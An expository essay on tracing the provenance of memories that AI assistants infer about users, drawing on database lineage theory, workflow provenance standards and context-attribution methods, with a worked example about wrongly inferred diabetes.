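# Provenance tracking for what AI assistants infer and remember about their users

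## What do assistants remember about people, and what would it mean to trace a memory?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude store claims and summaries about their users, called *memories*, which they may use in later conversations. A memory might record that someone is vegetarian or that a project deadline moved to September. Users state some of this information outright. Memories that the system concludes from what a user said or did are called *inferred memories*. *Provenance* is the record of which sources and steps produced a piece of data. Databases and scientific workflows have included such records for decades, so that anyone who doubts a figure can trace it to its source. It is much less clear whether this can work for a sentence that a language model wrote about a person.

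Assistants' memory features are new and have changed quickly. ChatGPT first got one in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of its redesign, the system wrote those early memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads across many past chats and composes a picture of the user without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process, and users review the result through a summary page. Anthropic has gone roughly the other way. Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude now adds to a list of short topic files while the user chats, and that the user can open, edit or delete each file. A note written during a chat is easier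 to trace than a picture composed from two years of chats, because there is one obvious place to look for its source.

### From message to memory

The system first stores the user's messages and often other material. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The original message, file or email, as first stored, is the *source record*. Next, a model reads part of this material and extracts claims that look useful for later. A model then merges, rewrites or summarizes messages or older memories into new ones, which is called *consolidation*. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that the user went there. Finally, when the user asks something new, the system retrieves the memories that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text the model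 reads before it answers. For example, a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas then gets vegetarian ones.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same process as three functions. Let M be the store of memories and φ the new material. Formation produces candidate memories, M′ = F(M, φ). Evolution merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards what seems useless, which gives the next store, E(M′). Retrieval computes what the model will read, R(M, o, Q), from the store, the current observation o and the task Q. The definitions don't constrain the internal structure of M, so a system can implement all three functions without keeping a pointer from any memory back to φ, and a designer who wants provenance has to add it. F also takes the old store as an input, so new memories can be based on old ones and repeat their mistakes.

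All of this concerns memories stored as text, which a person can read and a program can reference. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes systems that instead write experience into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model recalls it without retrieving any text. Another survey, *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), notes that this close integration limits direct control over the stored information. There is no separate item to open, label or delete. Tracing a fact in the weights to its source is a different research problem with different tools, and it is out of scope here.

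### Stated and inferred

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two hops from messages to conclusions. In the first, the system extracts facts that the user expressed. In the second, it uses general knowledge to derive things the user never said. In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave from her manager. The first hop extracts the facts that she has a manager and wants sick leave. The second can produce inferences about her role at work, her relationship with the manager and her health. The paper reserves the word "memory" for the first hop because that is how the word is used in deployed systems. But those systems store the results of both hops, so any inference the system keeps also counts as a memory here.

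*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that assistants store both what users tell them and what they infer. It examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Users had explicitly requested very few of these entries. A language model graded how well each entry followed from the user's history, on a five-point scale. It placed 77% in the top two grades, "directly stated" and "paraphrased/summarized", and rated 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

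The examples are more informative than the percentages. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The grader called that a logical inference, which seems fair. Another user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The grader called that "weakly supported", although it is a reasonable guess. Some of the lowest grades probably went to accurate entries, because the grader never saw the files that users had uploaded. When one person attached a file and asked for a cover letter, ChatGPT stored the person's name. The grader marked the name as unsupported, but it may well have been in the file.

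### Lineage and source labels

The *lineage* of a memory is the chain of sources and steps that produced it, back to the source records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that each time a system writes a memory, it should attach the type of source, a timestamp, who or what wrote the memory, the supporting evidence, the operation that transformed it, a confidence and a history of updates. They also want the store to keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate. If the system doesn't record this information when it writes a memory, anyone who checks that memory later has only its wording to examine.

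A memory's wording may not show where it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a memory that reads "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said so, or it may come from a third party's report that the user never confirmed. After consolidation, the two memories can be identical. A *source label* fixes this by recording whether the user, the assistant, a tool or a third party asserted the memory. The label matters most when an assistant acts on what it remembers. Zhan and colleagues point out that a calendar tool can confirm that a slot is free, but that does not mean the user wants to book it.

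A label still provides much less than a lineage because it doesn't link to the original message, so nobody can use it to reread what the user wrote. It can even mislead when a memory is inferred. Labeling "User likes Nirvana" with the source "user" hides the fact that the assistant drew that conclusion from the user's messages.

### Three messages and three claims

A hypothetical user sends an assistant three messages over some weeks. In m1, the user asks for low-sugar breakfasts. In m2, they ask which blood sugar meter is easiest to use. In m3, they mention that their father has type 2 diabetes and that they cook for him. The system stores three claims.

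| Claim | What it rests on | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "the user has diabetes" | m1 and m2 together | No |
| B: "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals" | m1 and m2 together; also m3 alone | Yes |
| C: "remind the user about their own blood sugar" | A | No |

Claude would not store any of these by default, since Anthropic keeps health information out of memory unless the user opts in. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

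Claim A is a reasonable guess for someone who has read only m1 and m2, but those messages don't specify whom the meter is for. B is the safer conclusion because it leaves that open too. A source *supports* a memory when the source, read by itself, justifies it. Wang and colleagues treat support as a matter of degree. Taking the source as given has to raise the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the checkers fix in advance. m1 and m2 would therefore support A under a lenient threshold but not under a strict one.

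Suppose the user opens the settings and finds a bare list of claims A, B and C. The user knows A is false and deletes it. Claim C is easier to miss because it doesn't mention diabetes and looks more like an instruction than a belief. If it stays, the assistant keeps asking about blood sugar and the user concludes that deletion doesn't work. Claim B looks like part of the same mistake, so a cautious user may delete it too and lose the only useful memory.

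An *auditor* is someone other than the user and the system's developers who checks memories, such as a regulator or researcher. Auditors are worse off because they don't know the user. The three claims are also consistent with each other, since a person with diabetes would need such meals and might well want reminders. An auditor who sees only the list could therefore mistake the error for corroboration.

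The lineage shows that A traces back to m1 and m2, and the user says nothing about their own health in either message. C traces back only to A, so it has no support once A is removed. B also traces back to m3, so it still has support. The user can remove A and C, keep B, and see why.

Even in this tidy case, m3, the message that explains the glucose meter, is in B's lineage but not in A's. Someone who inspects only A will therefore find thin evidence for it and no evidence against it. A lineage records what the system used when it wrote a claim, so anything the system overlooked has to be found another way, here by looking at a neighbouring claim.

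### What oversight means for a memory

Oversight of memories here means that a user or an auditor can find an unjustified claim, see why the system holds it, and make the system change it. A bare list of memories helps users find and change claims, at least those they recognize as wrong, but it doesn't show anyone why the system holds them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports a related gap from its interviews, where a participant complained that the system reveals what the updated memory is but not which memory it used. The full trail runs from a source to a memory and then from that memory to an answer, and the complaint concerns the second half.

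Real errors resemble claim A. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences, which were conclusions a model could draw, not memories that ChatGPT had stored. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the role, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. The tool gave another participant a different name, taken from unrelated content. It described a third participant's single request as a habit, and that participant wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." All three errors are easy to recognize next to the original message, but almost impossible for an outsider to recognize from the claim alone.

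Fifteen of the 215 inferences were accurate but still made participants uncomfortable, and some participants wanted to restrict who could use such an inference rather than correct it. Lineage is less useful in these cases because it can show how the system came to know something, but the user's objection is about whether anyone has permission to know it, even if the inference is justified.

### True, or only faithful

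A memory is true if it matches the world, and faithful if it adds nothing to what its source contains. It can be either one without the other. "User likes Nirvana" goes beyond the message it came from but may well be true. A memory that the user is in Singapore can be faithful to what the user typed and still be false a week later, after the user has flown home.

Studies of memory quality measure either faithfulness or truth, and their figures are easy to confuse. The 77% that Dash and colleagues report measures faithfulness, because their grader compared entries with transcripts and could not check the facts. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants, who were best placed to judge the truth, rated 77.2% of inferences as accurate. The two figures are close only by coincidence. Dash and colleagues also report a cruder measure of faithfulness, the share of an entry's words that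 occur in the user's own text. It averages 84% over the full history and 47% for the latest message alone. Claim A would score rather well on this measure because "has" and "diabetes" both appear in m3, where they describe the father.

A recorded link does not establish support either. Wang and colleagues distinguish derivation, where one text is produced by transforming another, from support, where one text justifies another. A botched summary derives from its source but is not supported by it, and a false memory can trigger an action without justifying it. Checking for support catches this kind of failure but not a mistaken source. Suppose the user had misunderstood, and the father's doctor had only warned him about his blood sugar. Then m3 would be wrong, but B would still follow from it, so an auditor who traced B to m3 and read both would find no error. Only the user or the father could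 correct m3.

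## How do databases trace a result to the records behind it?

A relational database stores data in tables and answers a query by computing a new table from them. Because the query specifies every step, software can automatically work out which source rows produced a given result row. Cui and Widom's *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* describes a financial database that lists "promising" industries. An industry qualifies if one of its stocks has risen above the average price paid for it and costs less than 40 times its earnings. When the user traces the entry "computer", the software returns four rows about a single stock: its latest price, its earnings and two purchases. It leaves out purchases of another computer stock because that stock did not meet the conditions.

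A user who doubts claim A would also want to trace it to the records behind it. Databases can do this for query results because queries have properties that language models lack, and the exact definitions show where tracing depends on those properties.

### The three messages as a query

The three messages from the diabetes example can serve as a small database if fixed rules replace the model. Suppose m1 (low-sugar breakfasts) is a row in a table called Food, m2 (the blood sugar meter) is a row in Devices, and m3 (the father with type 2 diabetes) is a row in Family. Two queries then produce claim A, "the user has diabetes", and claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals":

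A = π_user(σ_low-sugar(Food) ⋈ σ_meter(Devices))

B = π_user(σ_low-sugar(Food) ⋈ σ_meter(Devices)) ∪ π_user(σ_diabetes(Family))

Selection, σ, keeps the rows that meet a condition. Join, ⋈, combines matching rows from two tables, which here means rows from the same user. Projection, π, keeps only some columns and merges any rows that become identical. Union, ∪, pools two tables and also merges duplicates. So A holds for anyone who asked both for low-sugar food and about a meter, and B holds for the same people plus anyone who cooks for a relative with diabetes. The rule for A is bad, but its results still have provenance, because provenance only describes how a result came about.

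### Lineage sets

Cui and Widom define lineage as a set of source rows. It contains no steps, unlike lineage in the sense used so far, so *lineage set* is a clearer name for it. Take an operator Op, such as a join, that computes a table from the tables T₁, …, Tₘ, and a row t in the result. The lineage set of t consists of the largest subsets T₁*, …, Tₘ* that meet two conditions:

- Op(T₁*, …, Tₘ*) = {t}, so these rows together produce t and nothing else.
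- For every row r in any Tᵢ*, Op(T₁*, …, {r}, …, Tₘ*) ≠ ∅, which keeps out rows that contribute nothing.

For a query with several operators, the software applies the definition to the last operator and works backwards until it reaches the source tables. The last operator in B is the union, and both sides of it produce the user's row. One side leads back through the join to m1 and m2, and the other leads to m3, so B's lineage set is {m1, m2, m3}. A's lineage set is {m1, m2}.

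For simple queries like these, the software can find the source rows without storing any of this in advance. It reruns the join, restricted to the values in the row the user doubts, and returns the source rows that match. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) call this the lazy approach in their survey *Provenance in Databases*. The eager approach attaches annotations to the source rows and carries them through each operator into the result. Lazy tracing works only while the source data and the query are still available.

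A lineage set doesn't show how the sources combine. A claim that needed all three messages would have the same set as B, but if the user withdraws m1, the system should delete that claim and keep B.

### Why-provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) named two kinds of provenance: why-provenance, the source data that account for a result's existence, and where-provenance, the places in the sources that its content came from.

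Why-provenance is a collection of sets of source rows. Let I be the database, Q the query and t a row in the result Q(I). A *witness* for t is any subset J of I for which t is in Q(J), meaning that the rows in J are enough to produce t. Five of the eight subsets of the three messages are witnesses for B: {m1, m2} and the four subsets that contain m3.

Some of those witnesses contain rows that aren't needed to produce B. Why-provenance therefore keeps a smaller collection, the *witness basis*, which the software builds as it evaluates the query. A source row r starts with {{r}}. A union or projection pools the collections of the rows it merges, and a join unites each set on one side with each set on the other. For B, the join turns {{m1}} and {{m2}} into {{m1, m2}}, and the union adds {m3}, giving {{m1, m2}, {m3}}. A's basis is {{m1, m2}}. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains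 a member of the basis, so two sets are enough to represent B's five witnesses. The smaller collection matters much more in a large database, where the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the number of rows. If the user withdraws m1, the basis shows that {m3} still supports B.

One weakness is that the basis depends on how the query is written. Suppose a developer adds a redundant rule, that B also holds for anyone who cooks for a diabetic relative and asks for low-sugar food. Cooking for the relative was already enough, so the answers stay the same on every possible database, but the basis now includes {m1, m3}. Cheney and colleagues explain that keeping only *minimal* witnesses, which contain no smaller witness, avoids this problem. That removes {m1, m3}, and equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses. A similar guarantee would be valuable for memory systems,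 where developers often reword prompts.

### How-provenance

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents a result's provenance as a polynomial whose variables stand for source rows. Multiplication means that rows were used together, as in a join, and addition means alternative derivations, as when a union or projection merges rows. A's provenance is then m1·m2, and B's is m1·m2 + m3. Claim C, the reminder about the user's own blood sugar, rests on A alone, so its provenance is also m1·m2, which identifies the original messages rather than the intermediate claim.

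These polynomials have natural numbers as coefficients and follow the usual rules of school algebra, but without subtraction, so they form a commutative semiring. The number 0 marks a row that is absent, and 1 marks a row that is present but not tracked. Databases rearrange queries to run them faster, for example by changing the order of joins. Green and colleagues show that the standard rearrangements remain valid for annotated tables if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring.

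Their paper has a good example of what the polynomials add. Two result rows have the same lineage set, {r, s}, but the first has the polynomial 2r² + rs and the second has 2s² + rs. The term 2r² means that two derivations each use r twice, and 2s² means the same for s. If someone stops trusting r and sets it to 0, 2r² + rs becomes 0 and 2s² + rs becomes 2s², so only the second row remains in the result.

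For claim B, the polynomial contains no more information than the witness basis. It would contain more if a background process derived A from m1 and m2 on two different nights. A's polynomial would then be 2·m1·m2, while its basis would still be {{m1, m2}}. An auditor should not treat the 2 as additional evidence, because it only records that the derivation was repeated.

A system that stores the polynomial can always recover the simpler forms. Dropping the coefficients and exponents gives the witness basis, and pooling the sets in the basis gives the lineage set, but neither step can be reversed in general.

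### Putting other values into the polynomial

Green and colleagues also prove that a system can compute a polynomial once and evaluate it later in any commutative semiring, with the same result as if the query had used those values from the start. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, uses this to compute values such as confidence scores and access levels.

Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to concern the user's own household, since people also ask questions on behalf of friends. Let m1 have 0.9, m2 have 0.8 and m3 have 0.95. Tannen's rule for confidence multiplies the scores of sources used jointly and takes the highest score among alternatives. For B this gives

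max(0.9 × 0.8, 0.95) = max(0.72, 0.95) = 0.95.

For access levels, suppose m1 is public, m2 is confidential and m3 is secret. When a derivation uses several records together, it takes the strictest of their levels. If a result can be derived in more than one way, it takes the most lenient level among those derivations.

| What to compute | Joint use (·) | Alternatives (+) | A: m1·m2 | B: m1·m2 + m3 |
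|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim survive without m1? | and | or | no | yes |
| Number of derivations | multiply | add | 1 | 2 |
| Confidence | multiply | highest | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Access level | strictest | most lenient | confidential | confidential |

Claim A is false but still scores 0.72, because the calculation accounts for doubts about the messages and treats the step from messages to claim as certain. That is reasonable for a join, whose output follows with certainty from its inputs, but A's weak point is the guess made from the messages. A memory system could give that step its own variable, g, and write A as g·m1·m2. With g = 0.3, the score falls to about 0.22. ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that Cheney and colleagues describe, similarly includes the name of the rule in the provenance expression. Someone still has to decide how reliable the guess was, because the algebra doesn't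 provide a value for g.

A confidence score of this kind is also different from a probability. Cheney and colleagues work through a case with the polynomial t1·t4 + t1·t5, where the three rows have probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The probability that at least one derivation holds is 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.56. Tannen's rule would give 0.42, the score of the better derivation. The 0.56 is correct only if the rows are independent, which messages from one person rarely are. For example, if the user asked for low-sugar breakfasts on behalf of a friend, the question about the meter was probably for that friend too.

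The access level for B needs a similar warning. B is confidential rather than secret because anyone who may read m1 and m2 could derive it without m3. In a database, the result row is the same whichever derivation produced it, so showing it reveals nothing about m3. But a model that has read m3 might write "diabetic-friendly meals, for the father", which reveals the secret message.

### Where-provenance, quotation and paraphrase

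The where-provenance of a value in a query result is the set of source *locations*, or table cells, from which the query copied it. Cheney and colleagues illustrate this with a query that lists travel agencies offering boat tours. The name of one agency, HarborCruz, is in both the table of agencies and the table of tours, and the wording of the query determines which cell it copies. The row containing each copied cell always belongs to the result's lineage set.

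For a memory, a location would be a span of characters in a message. Suppose the system stores B together with the words "my father has type 2 diabetes" and their position in m3. Anyone with access to m3 can check that the quotation matches the message without trusting the model that picked it. No other kind of provenance allows such an easy check on a model's output.

B is a paraphrase, and no message contains the words "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", so it has no where-provenance even though its why-provenance is good. Computed values cause the same problem in databases. In the survey's travel data, boat trips to Monterey cost $200 and $400, so their average is $300, which appears in none of the source cells. The lineage set still contains both trips because the query specifies that they are averaged, but a paraphrase has no query to consult.

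Matching shared words is no substitute, since it would link claim A to m3, the message about the father. An exact quotation shows that the words are in the message, but someone still has to judge whether they support the claim.

### What the guarantees assume

The survey's comparisons cover queries built from selection, projection, join, union and the renaming of columns. In each case the software has the query, which is how it found B's witness basis by following the join and the union. A developer may have a model's prompt and all its weights, but neither shows a step that joins m1 with m2, so nobody can read the polynomial from them. When a program's inner workings are unknown, a common fallback is to assume that every output depends on every input. Under that assumption, if all three messages were in the prompt, B's polynomial would become m1·m2·m3. A system that relied on this polynomial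 would drop B when the user withdrew m1, although m3 alone is enough to support B.

The definition of a witness doesn't depend on the structure of the query, so a developer could in principle find witnesses by running the model on every subset of the messages and checking whether it writes B. That takes eight runs for three messages and more than a billion for thirty. Faster methods rely on the other assumptions.

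One of these is that the operators are deterministic, so a query returns the same rows whenever it runs on the same data. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it might write A in only six out of ten runs on the same two messages. There is then no yes-or-no answer to whether {m1, m2} is a witness. Fixing the randomness makes a run repeatable, but the result may still change if the developer rewords the prompt.

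Deciding whether two results are the same is also harder. Database rows are identical when their values are, but "User has diabetes" and "user is diabetic" are different strings. A person or another model has to decide that they make the same claim before the polynomial can add them as alternative derivations. If the system wrongly merges two similar claims, it records an alternative derivation that doesn't exist, and the merged claim will seem to be supported even after its real source is lost.

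The guarantees also depend on monotonicity, the property that adding data never removes a result. Any set that contains a witness is therefore also a witness, which is why B's two basis sets can represent five witnesses. A model can break this rule, as claim A shows. A model that reads only m1 and m2 may well conclude that the user has diabetes. If the prompt also included m3, the model probably wouldn't conclude this, because the father is the reason for the meter. So {m1, m2} would be a witness for A, but {m1, m2, m3} would not.

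Databases have trouble with this too. The difference operator keeps the rows of one table that are absent from another, so a new row in the second table can remove a result. Cheney and colleagues report two ways to handle this. The lineage-set definition includes the whole second table, since any row in it could have affected the result. Trio, a database system for uncertain data, records only the row from the first table. For claim A, the lineage-set rule would include all the user's messages and Trio's rule would leave out m3, so neither would help an auditor much. Tannen wrote in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information, which a system must also do when new facts defeat an old conclusion.

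An inference can also depend on the model's own knowledge. The guess behind A uses the fact that people who buy blood sugar meters often have diabetes, which is in none of the messages. Similarly, a query can contain a constant that produces a result row without any source row. Cheney and colleagues give such a row an empty lineage set and distinguish this from having no lineage, which applies to a row that isn't in the result. In the algebra, the row's polynomial is 1, so deleting source rows never removes it. A memory that the model made up also has no source, so deleting messages would never remove it either. Memory systems should record the empty set explicitly, since a blank field could also mean that nobody kept the record.

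### What carries over to memories

A memory system can store all of these structures, including a set of message identifiers, a set of sets, a polynomial, and a span of characters, but it can't prove that they are right. Database software computes them from the query, whereas a memory system has to get them from another source, most likely the model that wrote the memory or another model that checks it. Because there is no query to invert, the system also can't trace provenance lazily and has to record it when it writes the memory.

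By logging the prompt, a system can keep an exact record of *exposure*, meaning which sources were in the model's input when it wrote a memory. Exposure is weaker than a lineage set because it rules out messages the model never received but may include many that played no part. Developers can design the system to narrow the record. *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) describes procedures that use a program's known properties where there are any and still work where there are none. One useful property is that a program handles each input separately. If a model extracts facts from one message at a time, with no older memories in its prompt, each fact can come only from that message or from the model's general knowledge. This no longer helps once a claim such as A combines several messages.

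Why-provenance keeps much of its practical value because people can check each set separately. An auditor can read m1 and m2 without m3 and judge whether B follows. This tests only whether the two messages support B, which is less than a database witness guarantees. The model may have written B because of m3 alone, in which case {m1, m2} supports B but had no *influence* on it, meaning that removing those messages would not have changed what the model wrote.

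The arithmetic on polynomials remains valid, but any error in a polynomial carries over into every result computed from it. If the system records m1·m2·m3 for B when the correct polynomial is m1·m2 + m3, B's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.68, its access level rises to secret, and it disappears when the user withdraws m1. I would therefore be wary of any score computed from a polynomial that a model supplied and nobody checked.

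Where-provenance still allows a full check, but only of quotations. The user never stated the claim in an inferred memory, so the system can quote only the evidence for it.

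## Can a language model's inference be recorded like a step in a scientific workflow?

A scientific workflow is a chain of programs, each working on the output of earlier ones. Many of these programs can't be inspected, so the systems that run workflows can't work out provenance from a query and have to record it while the programs run. Memory systems have the same limitation, which makes workflows the closer precedent.

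*Provenance for Computational Tasks* (Freire, Koop and colleagues, 2008) describes a workflow that turns a CT scan into an image. One step reads the scan from a file, the next extracts the surface where the scan has the value 67, and the last displays it. *Prospective provenance* is the recipe for such a task, with its steps, their order and settings such as the 67. *Retrospective provenance* is the log of what actually ran, including each step's inputs and outputs, who started it, and when it began and ended. If someone later discovers that the scanner was defective, they can use the log to find every image that depends on its scans.

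Workflow systems differ in what else they record. VisTrails, a system for exploring data visually, also stores the history of changes to the workflow itself, because its users refine a workflow many times. Taverna, a system for bioinformatics, could call web services run by other institutions, which could change them or shut them down. Scientists therefore relied on other people's closed programs long before they used language models.

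A log covers only what its designers chose to capture. Freire and colleagues point out that a workflow system can miss temporary files that a program creates on its own. Monitoring the whole operating system catches those files, but it produces so many records that people struggle to search them. In a memory system, a log can easily miss text in the prompt other than the user's messages, such as older memories. Claim C, the reminder about the user's own blood sugar, is based only on claim A, so a system that logged only messages would have no record of C's source.

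### Claim A as a PROV graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a common vocabulary for provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium, has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or running software. The relations point backwards in time: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another.

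Suppose a background process wrote claim A, "the user has diabetes", one night, before the user sent m3, the message about the father. The model had read m1 (low-sugar breakfasts), m2 (the blood sugar meter) and m4 (a question about train times).

| PROV statement | Meaning | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| entity(m1), entity(m2), entity(m4) | The three messages | Log |
| entity(instructions) | The developer's prompt for writing memories, which PROV treats as a *plan* | Log |
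| agent(model) | The model, with its exact version | Log |
| activity(write) | The run on 5 October 2026, from 02:14:07 to 02:14:11, with its settings | Log |
| wasAssociatedWith(write, model, instructions) | This model carried out the run under this plan | Log |
| used(write, m1), used(write, m2), used(write, m4) | The model's input contained these messages | Log |
| entity(A), wasGeneratedBy(A, write) | The run produced claim A | Log |
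| wasDerivedFrom(A, m1), wasDerivedFrom(A, m2) | A came from these two messages | Someone's judgment |

A doubtful user cares about the last row, which the log can't supply. W3C explains why with the example of a painter who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter used that paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Here m4 corresponds to the unused paint. Derivation also requires that the source affected the result in some way, and W3C deliberately doesn't specify how to determine that.

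Newer work describes in more detail what a system can log. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to AI agents, which earlier extensions didn't cover, and records their prompts, responses and decisions as part of the wider workflow. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, recommends that whenever a model's output steers a scientific workflow, the record should include the model's version, the exact input, the settings, any confidence estimate, the decision rule and the action that followed. Most of these items could also be recorded for memories, but the decision rule couldn't, because claim A has no rule that anyone could write down.

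### What breaks when the step is a language model

The 67 in the CT workflow is a rule anyone can read, and a radiologist who thinks it is wrong can try 60 and compare the images. The plan behind claim A might be "note lasting facts about the user", which doesn't mention meters or diabetes. So the prospective provenance can be complete and still leave out the guess that needs checking.

Scientists also verify a log by running the workflow again, but the randomness of language models makes this harder. Developers can remove most of that randomness by making the model choose the most probable next word every time. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) generated all the answers in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* this way, so they could treat a second run on an identical prompt as a copy of the first. But if the product's model picked words at random when it wrote the memory, the repeatable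 run doesn't follow the procedure under investigation.

Sometimes nobody outside the company can rerun the step, because companies retire the models they host and logging a model's version number doesn't restore access to it. OpenAI has also changed the process behind ChatGPT's memories twice since 2024, so running today's process on messages from 2024 would test a different system.

The log still has other uses. If a developer discovers that one model version tends to turn questions about health into diagnoses, they can use the version field to find every memory that version wrote, much as a researcher can use scan file names to find the images from a defective scanner.

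### Exposure, support and influence

A settings page might show message m2 next to claim A with the label "based on this message". The link could mean that m2 was in the model's input (exposure), that m2 justifies A (support), or that the model would not have written A without m2 (influence). Wang and colleagues keep these relations separate because people establish them in different ways.

| Relation | How to establish it | Cost for n sources | Needs the original model? |
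|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Log the full input | No extra model runs | No |
| Support | Have a person or another model read source and claim together | n judgments, more if sources work jointly | No |
| Influence | Remove a source and run the model again | n runs, more if sources work jointly | Yes |

A system can directly observe only exposure, meaning which messages were in the prompt when the model produced a memory. But if exposure is the record of provenance, a prompt with two hundred messages gives every memory two hundred sources. An auditor also has to trust whoever keeps the log. Wang and colleagues reviewed the published descriptions of many tracing systems and found none that established protection against later changes to the records.

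Researchers often automate the support check with an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text implies another. Because the check needs only the two texts, an auditor can run it years later, when the original model is gone. Wang and colleagues warn that others can reproduce the result only if the checkers state their threshold.

The three relations can all differ for a single memory. Suppose the October run also wrote claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", and m3 arrived a week later. A developer repeats the run, leaving out one message at a time, and finds that B disappears only when m2 is missing.

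| Message | Exposure | Influence | Supports B by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1, low-sugar breakfasts | yes | no | no |
| m2, blood sugar meter | yes | yes | no |
| m3, father with diabetes | no | no | yes |
| m4, train times | yes | no | no |

Which column matters depends on the problem. A user who wonders why the assistant started to suggest such meals needs m2. A user deciding whether B should stay needs either m3, which the model had not seen when it wrote B, or m1 and m2 together. An auditor who suspects that the system reads messages it shouldn't needs the exposure column, including m4. A single unlabeled list of "sources" will mislead at least one of these people.

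### Measuring influence

Researchers have found a way around random reruns. Instead of waiting to see whether the model writes the memory again, they compute how probable the model finds the text that it already wrote. Let φ(S) be the logarithm of that probability when the input contains the set of messages S. The influence of message mᵢ is then

φ(all messages) − φ(all messages except mᵢ).

If the probability of B's exact wording falls from 0.60 to 0.03 without m2, the influence of m2 is ln(0.60/0.03) ≈ 3.0. If it falls only to 0.55 without m1, the influence of m1 is about 0.09. These scores apply to one wording, so they can overstate a source's importance if the model would have produced the same claim in other words without it.

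The exact calculation takes one evaluation for every source removed, which is a lot of computation for a background process that reads hundreds of messages. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates the scores from far fewer evaluations. It removes random subsets of the sources, records how the probability changes, and fits a linear model that gives most sources a weight of zero. In one example, 32 evaluations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This works because only a few sources usually matter for a given statement. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces computation by scoring groups of sources first and using a smaller model as a stand-in, with some loss of accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor once, using the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of the input. Analyzing each new memory would then take little computation.

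None of these shortcuts guarantees its accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee under an assumption about the model. For each token i (a word or piece of a word), let wᵢ run from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). The paper expands φ(w) as a Taylor series around w = 0, in which the terms of degree r describe joint effects of up to r tokens. The model is *stable* if, for every B > 0, the coefficients of degree r have a total size of at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) doesn't grow with r or with the length of the prompt. The coefficients of a stable model therefore shrink quickly as r grows. For such a model, on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations suffice to estimate every remove-one score to within about ε, and no algorithm with the same access can do fundamentally better. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt,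 although a longer prompt still makes each evaluation slower.

Liaw and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and found coefficients that shrink as the assumption requires. It is an open question whether the assumption holds for the far larger models behind assistants. The method requires adjusting attention inside the model, so a company could use it on its own model but an outside auditor couldn't.

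Even an exact remove-one score can miss a source's influence. Suppose the process runs again after m3 arrives and rewrites B from all four messages. The model still writes B without m2 because of m3, and without m3 because of m2, so every message scores close to zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle this by averaging a source's effect over all orders in which the sources could be added. If the model writes B whenever it sees m2 or m3, each gets ½, and m1 and m4 get 0. An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the messages, so it is practical only for short prompts.

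The competing source can also be the model's own weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page that correctly describes a programming command. If the model already learned the command in training, removing the page changes nothing, so the page scores near zero even though it supports the answer. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. Four attribution methods could not tell the two groups apart; the best was correct 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This test is slightly unfair to the methods, because they produce only scores and Trinh and colleagues had to devise the rule that turned scores into labels. But the additional training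 also changed the scores themselves. When the same method ranked the passages before and after that training, the agreement between rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

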